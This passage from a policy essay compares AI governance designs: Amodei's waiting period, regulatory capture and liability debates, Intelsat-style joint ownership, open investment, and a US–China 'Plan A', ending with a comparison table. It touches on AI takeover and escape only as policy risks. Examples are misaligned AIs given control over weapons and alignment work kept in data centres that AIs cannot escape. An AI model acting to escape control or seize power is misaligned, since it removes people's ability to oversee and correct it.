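Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Its effect depends on how fast AI research becomes. If a new generation takes a year to build, a 90-day wait makes little difference. If AI could build its own successor in a week, the pace would depend almost entirely on the wait. A developer could then complete at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and 26 with a 14-day wait.

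Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days for itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributed the difference between this and a 90-day wait to pressure from investors and competitors, though Amodei said that the period might grow. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day period in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations to reach critical levels of capability once it began improving itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, compared with about 18 months if each wait were 90 days.

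Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so at the longer figure of 90 days, two to four waits could use up that lead if China did not wait too. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers could keep using older models for research during the waits. Amodei would combine the law with tighter chip controls and talks with Beijing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate.

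Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is better evidence of restraint than a promise, because the company gave up time in a close race. But Parekh notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic could abandon them.

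OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal on the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and each company would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes them as writing that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A limit on capability is harder to evade by working faster, but it requires someone to measure capability, and the abilities that matter most are already becoming harder to test.

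### Who would the rules protect?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs, while firms that make many small custom models cannot. If testing and embedded evaluators cost $100 million a year, that would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and five times the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million.

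His objection is much weaker against Amodei's version, which leaves out most start-ups, than it would be against a law that covered every model. It would matter again if a small firm found a cheap way to reach the frontier, or if officials later lowered the threshold. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

Sacks fears a state that serves the leading companies, whereas the political scientist Dave Karpf distrusts the plan because he fears that those companies will write their own rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he does not want the industry to police itself, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed the rules. Both critics have reason to want legislators to hear from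 people other than Amodei, though neither objection shows that testing or a waiting period would fail.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm a product has caused, than on a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). New European liability rules take effect on 9 December. Liability doesn't require a regulator to predict which model will be dangerous, and it covers small firms as well as large ones. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and nobody could sue after a successful takeover. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, so that a firm that followed the rules can still be held liable for carelessness.

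A company that pulled ahead would still have to obey this law, because the state can fine it, close its data centres and arrest its managers. That threat works only while the state can overpower the company. It also doesn't restrain officials, who could abuse their power to block training by using it against a critic. To limit such abuse, Congress could require officials to publish reasons for each decision and allow a quick appeal to a court.

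State governments could also keep some power. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, while Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would treat self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk. If a president stopped enforcing the federal rules, California could still act against companies within its borders, including several of the most important.

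For now, the companies have only September's voluntary accord with the White House, which also provides for oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). VandeHei and Allen observed that Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### Shared ownership

Even a well-regulated American industry would leave other countries without a vote. Forethought has proposed Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system, as a model for sharing control. The United States and ten other countries founded it in 1964. Comsat, a company Congress had created, began with 61 per cent of the ownership and votes, but important decisions needed some support from other members. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's votes at 40 per cent.

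Intelsat gave the United States most of the control at the start, when it had most of the technology, and gave other countries a reason to join instead of building competing systems. In an AI version, one jointly owned project would train the models and sell access to them. Suppose the United States held 52 per cent of the votes, and the most dangerous steps, such as training a much stronger model, needed two-thirds. Washington could then run the project day to day, but it would need allies with about 15 per cent of the votes to take those steps. Members could also encrypt the weights so that nobody could run the model unless several governments supplied parts of the key.

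Joint control by a coalition of allies would reduce racing among them and make it harder for one president to use the system alone. It might not reduce the risk of war with China, which would face a coalition instead of a single country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

Intelsat's later history shows that a strong member can change its mind. Its members had agreed to consult each other before supporting competing systems that might cause Intelsat significant economic harm. In 1984 President Reagan declared that separate American systems were in the national interest, and private competitors soon followed. Nobody could force the United States to fully support Intelsat. This problem would be worse for AI if the data centres were in the United States, where American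 soldiers could seize them. Placing some of the data centres, part of each key and the chip factories abroad would give allies something to withhold, which would restrain Washington until its AI could design and build replacements.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more private companies develop AGI under the law of a host country, probably the United States, and sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. The companies would train the models, hold the weights and choose their customers, but the host government could stop them. Bostrom presents this arrangement as imperfect but one that governments could adopt quickly, since it builds on existing companies and familiar corporate law and needs no new treaty.

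Ownership could lower the hostility that drives a race, because a rival whose citizens owned a tenth of the winner would lose less by coming second. In the simple two-team model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the follower's enmity. With a lead of 0.1, cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 raises safety from 0.2 to 0.25, a modest gain.

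The benefits of open investment would go mainly to people and countries that could afford to invest. At the value Anthropic reached on its first day of trading, 1 per cent of the company was worth about $17.5 billion, more than some countries produce in a year. Shareholders can own a large part of a company and still have little influence over what it builds, and shareholders who want higher profits may oppose a pause. Open investment therefore reduces the risk of conflict more clearly than it reduces the risk of losing control.

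The host country would have to keep respecting foreigners' shares after they became enormously valuable. American courts have held that the constitutional right to compensation for seized property also covers property that friendly foreigners own in the United States. Seizing it would frighten other investors and might provoke retaliation against American property abroad. These deterrents are strong for an ordinary government but would weaken if superintelligence let the country prosper without foreign money or trade. A government could also leave the shares alone and tax most of the profits away.

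### A deal with China

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, wants to include China in the arrangement from the start. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends "Plan A" through a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group believes that most policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write down, step by step, how they would succeed, so it tried this with its own.

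Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the project, explains the deal. In the story, America always chooses wisely, but other countries behave as they naturally would and cheat when it benefits them. The two governments therefore need a deal that is safe even if each expects the other to break it. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few firms can design or make. They then find all the existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect the other's work.

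Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models in those data centres and selling them. The US and China set the same ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and people everywhere may use the results. In the mid-2030s the two governments pause AI development at the level of the most brilliant humans and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, inside data centres they cannot escape.

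China might accept because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than a defeat. It also shares some American fears about losing control. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly uses game theory to argue that risks such as misuse and misalignment, which build up as AI advances, could create the conditions for cooperation. The American leaders in the story agree because they cannot slow down alone. Real leaders may be less willing, since Trump opposed global rules at his November summit with Xi.

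One objection to the deal is that a country could hide chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two sides could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and inspectors could trace others through sellers' records. If a country owned 10 million chips, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 150,000. Smuggled chips are the least likely to appear in sellers' records, so they might make up a disproportionate share of the missing chips.

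The project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from such a hidden stock, though this depends on how quickly AI methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every year, then after six years the hidden 1.5 per cent could do about as much as all of the country's chips could at the start. Public research would help the cheating country, which could read about every improvement without sharing its own. But it would also help everyone else, and their permitted AI systems would have far more computing power for defence, so the cheat would be dangerous mainly if attack were much easier than defence.

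Others may accept that verification works but object to what it requires. Inspecting a few hundred data centres doesn't require watching the public, but if chips and methods keep improving, a university's computers might one day be enough to train a dangerous model. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that preventing this entirely could require authoritarian-seeming measures. The plan is meant to be finished before then. It also puts AI-driven industry into special zones that all parties monitor, partly because unequal growth could restart an arms race. If one economy grew by 150 per cent a year and another by 100 per cent, the ratio of the first to the second would increase about ninefold in ten years.

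A deal to slow AI development could also collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If two governments had shared every research result before their deal collapsed, they would resume the race with many more competitors close behind.

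Plan A deals unusually directly with the problem of a leader who stops obeying the rules. The two countries deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing capacity. This resembles MAIM, but the countries first agree on limits, and both sides have inspectors. Around 2040, when people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments would give the AIs final say over weapons and other means of taking power by force. A president would still run policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for a coup. This might bind a leader more firmly than a treaty could. It would also be extremely hard to undo, and if the AIs were not in fact aligned, giving them this control would itself be an AI takeover.

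*AI 2040* contrasts Plan A with four other American responses, called Plans B, C, D and S. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its co-authors, had made a similar comparison in an October 2025 essay, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. In the essay's Plan B, the US government takes the danger seriously and uses the American lead to slow down without a strong deal with China. In Plan C, only the leading company is willing to use its lead for safety. In Plan D, the company is mostly unwilling, and a small group of its staff do what they can. Greenblatt thought the risk of AI takeover rose at each step from A to D.

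A careful American state project would be closest to his Plan B. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone. Even if the winner aligned its AI, a tiny group could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Someone who expects a long American lead and trusts the officials in charge would find Plan B more attractive, especially if they thought China would cheat.

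### Keeping options open

All these designs depend on cooperation from Congress, a company, an ally or China. Frelinger and Mueller of RAND recommend a strategy, "AGI Rideout", that depends on it much less. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and try to keep as many long-term choices as possible, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Another RAND group, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), looked for agreement among rival strategies in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* and reached a compatible conclusion. They call for a global security architecture that keeps enough stability among competitors to build something better.

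The strategy affects the order in which a government should try different arrangements, though it does not settle who should own superintelligence. A government can regulate companies now and nationalise them later if regulation fails. Nationalising first and privatising later is harder, because the people running the state project would have to give up power that nobody could take from them. Defences such as secure software and spare chip factories would be useful whoever owned superintelligence.

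A resilient country also depends less on promises from whoever is ahead, because it has prepared for them to be broken. Resilience works only if superintelligence gives its holder a large advantage that others can survive, not a decisive one, and it doesn't protect against American leaders who use the technology against their own country. Waiting also has a drawback, because a deal that limits everyone is easier to reach while nobody knows who will win.

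### The designs compared

The table leaves out RAND's strategy, which could accompany any of the others.

| Design | Who trains | Who holds the weights | Who may use the models | Who can stop the work | Hazards it reduces most | Hazards it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State project with safety features | US government | US government | Users the government approves | Expert board, project leaders, staff in an emergency | Loss of control, misuse | War, seizure of power by a president |
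| One initial trainer, many sellers | One project first, then many firms | The project, and perhaps the firms | The firms' customers | The project's overseers, for new models | Seizure of power, loss of control from racing at home | War, misuse, racing in later training |
| Private development under law | Several companies | Each company | Customers, within safety rules | Federal regulators, perhaps states | Loss of control, seizure of power by a company | War, abuse of the power to block training |
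| Intelsat model | One jointly owned project | The project, perhaps with split keys | Members and approved customers | Members, by vote | Seizure of power by one country, misuse | War with excluded states, American withdrawal |
| Open global investment | One or more companies | Each company | Customers, under the host's law | Host government | War, by giving other countries a stake | Loss of control, seizure by the host |
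| Plan A | Dozens of companies in inspected data centres | Companies, in those data centres | People everywhere, up to a shared ceiling | The US and China | Loss of control, war, seizure of power | Hidden projects, collapse of the deal, intrusive monitoring |
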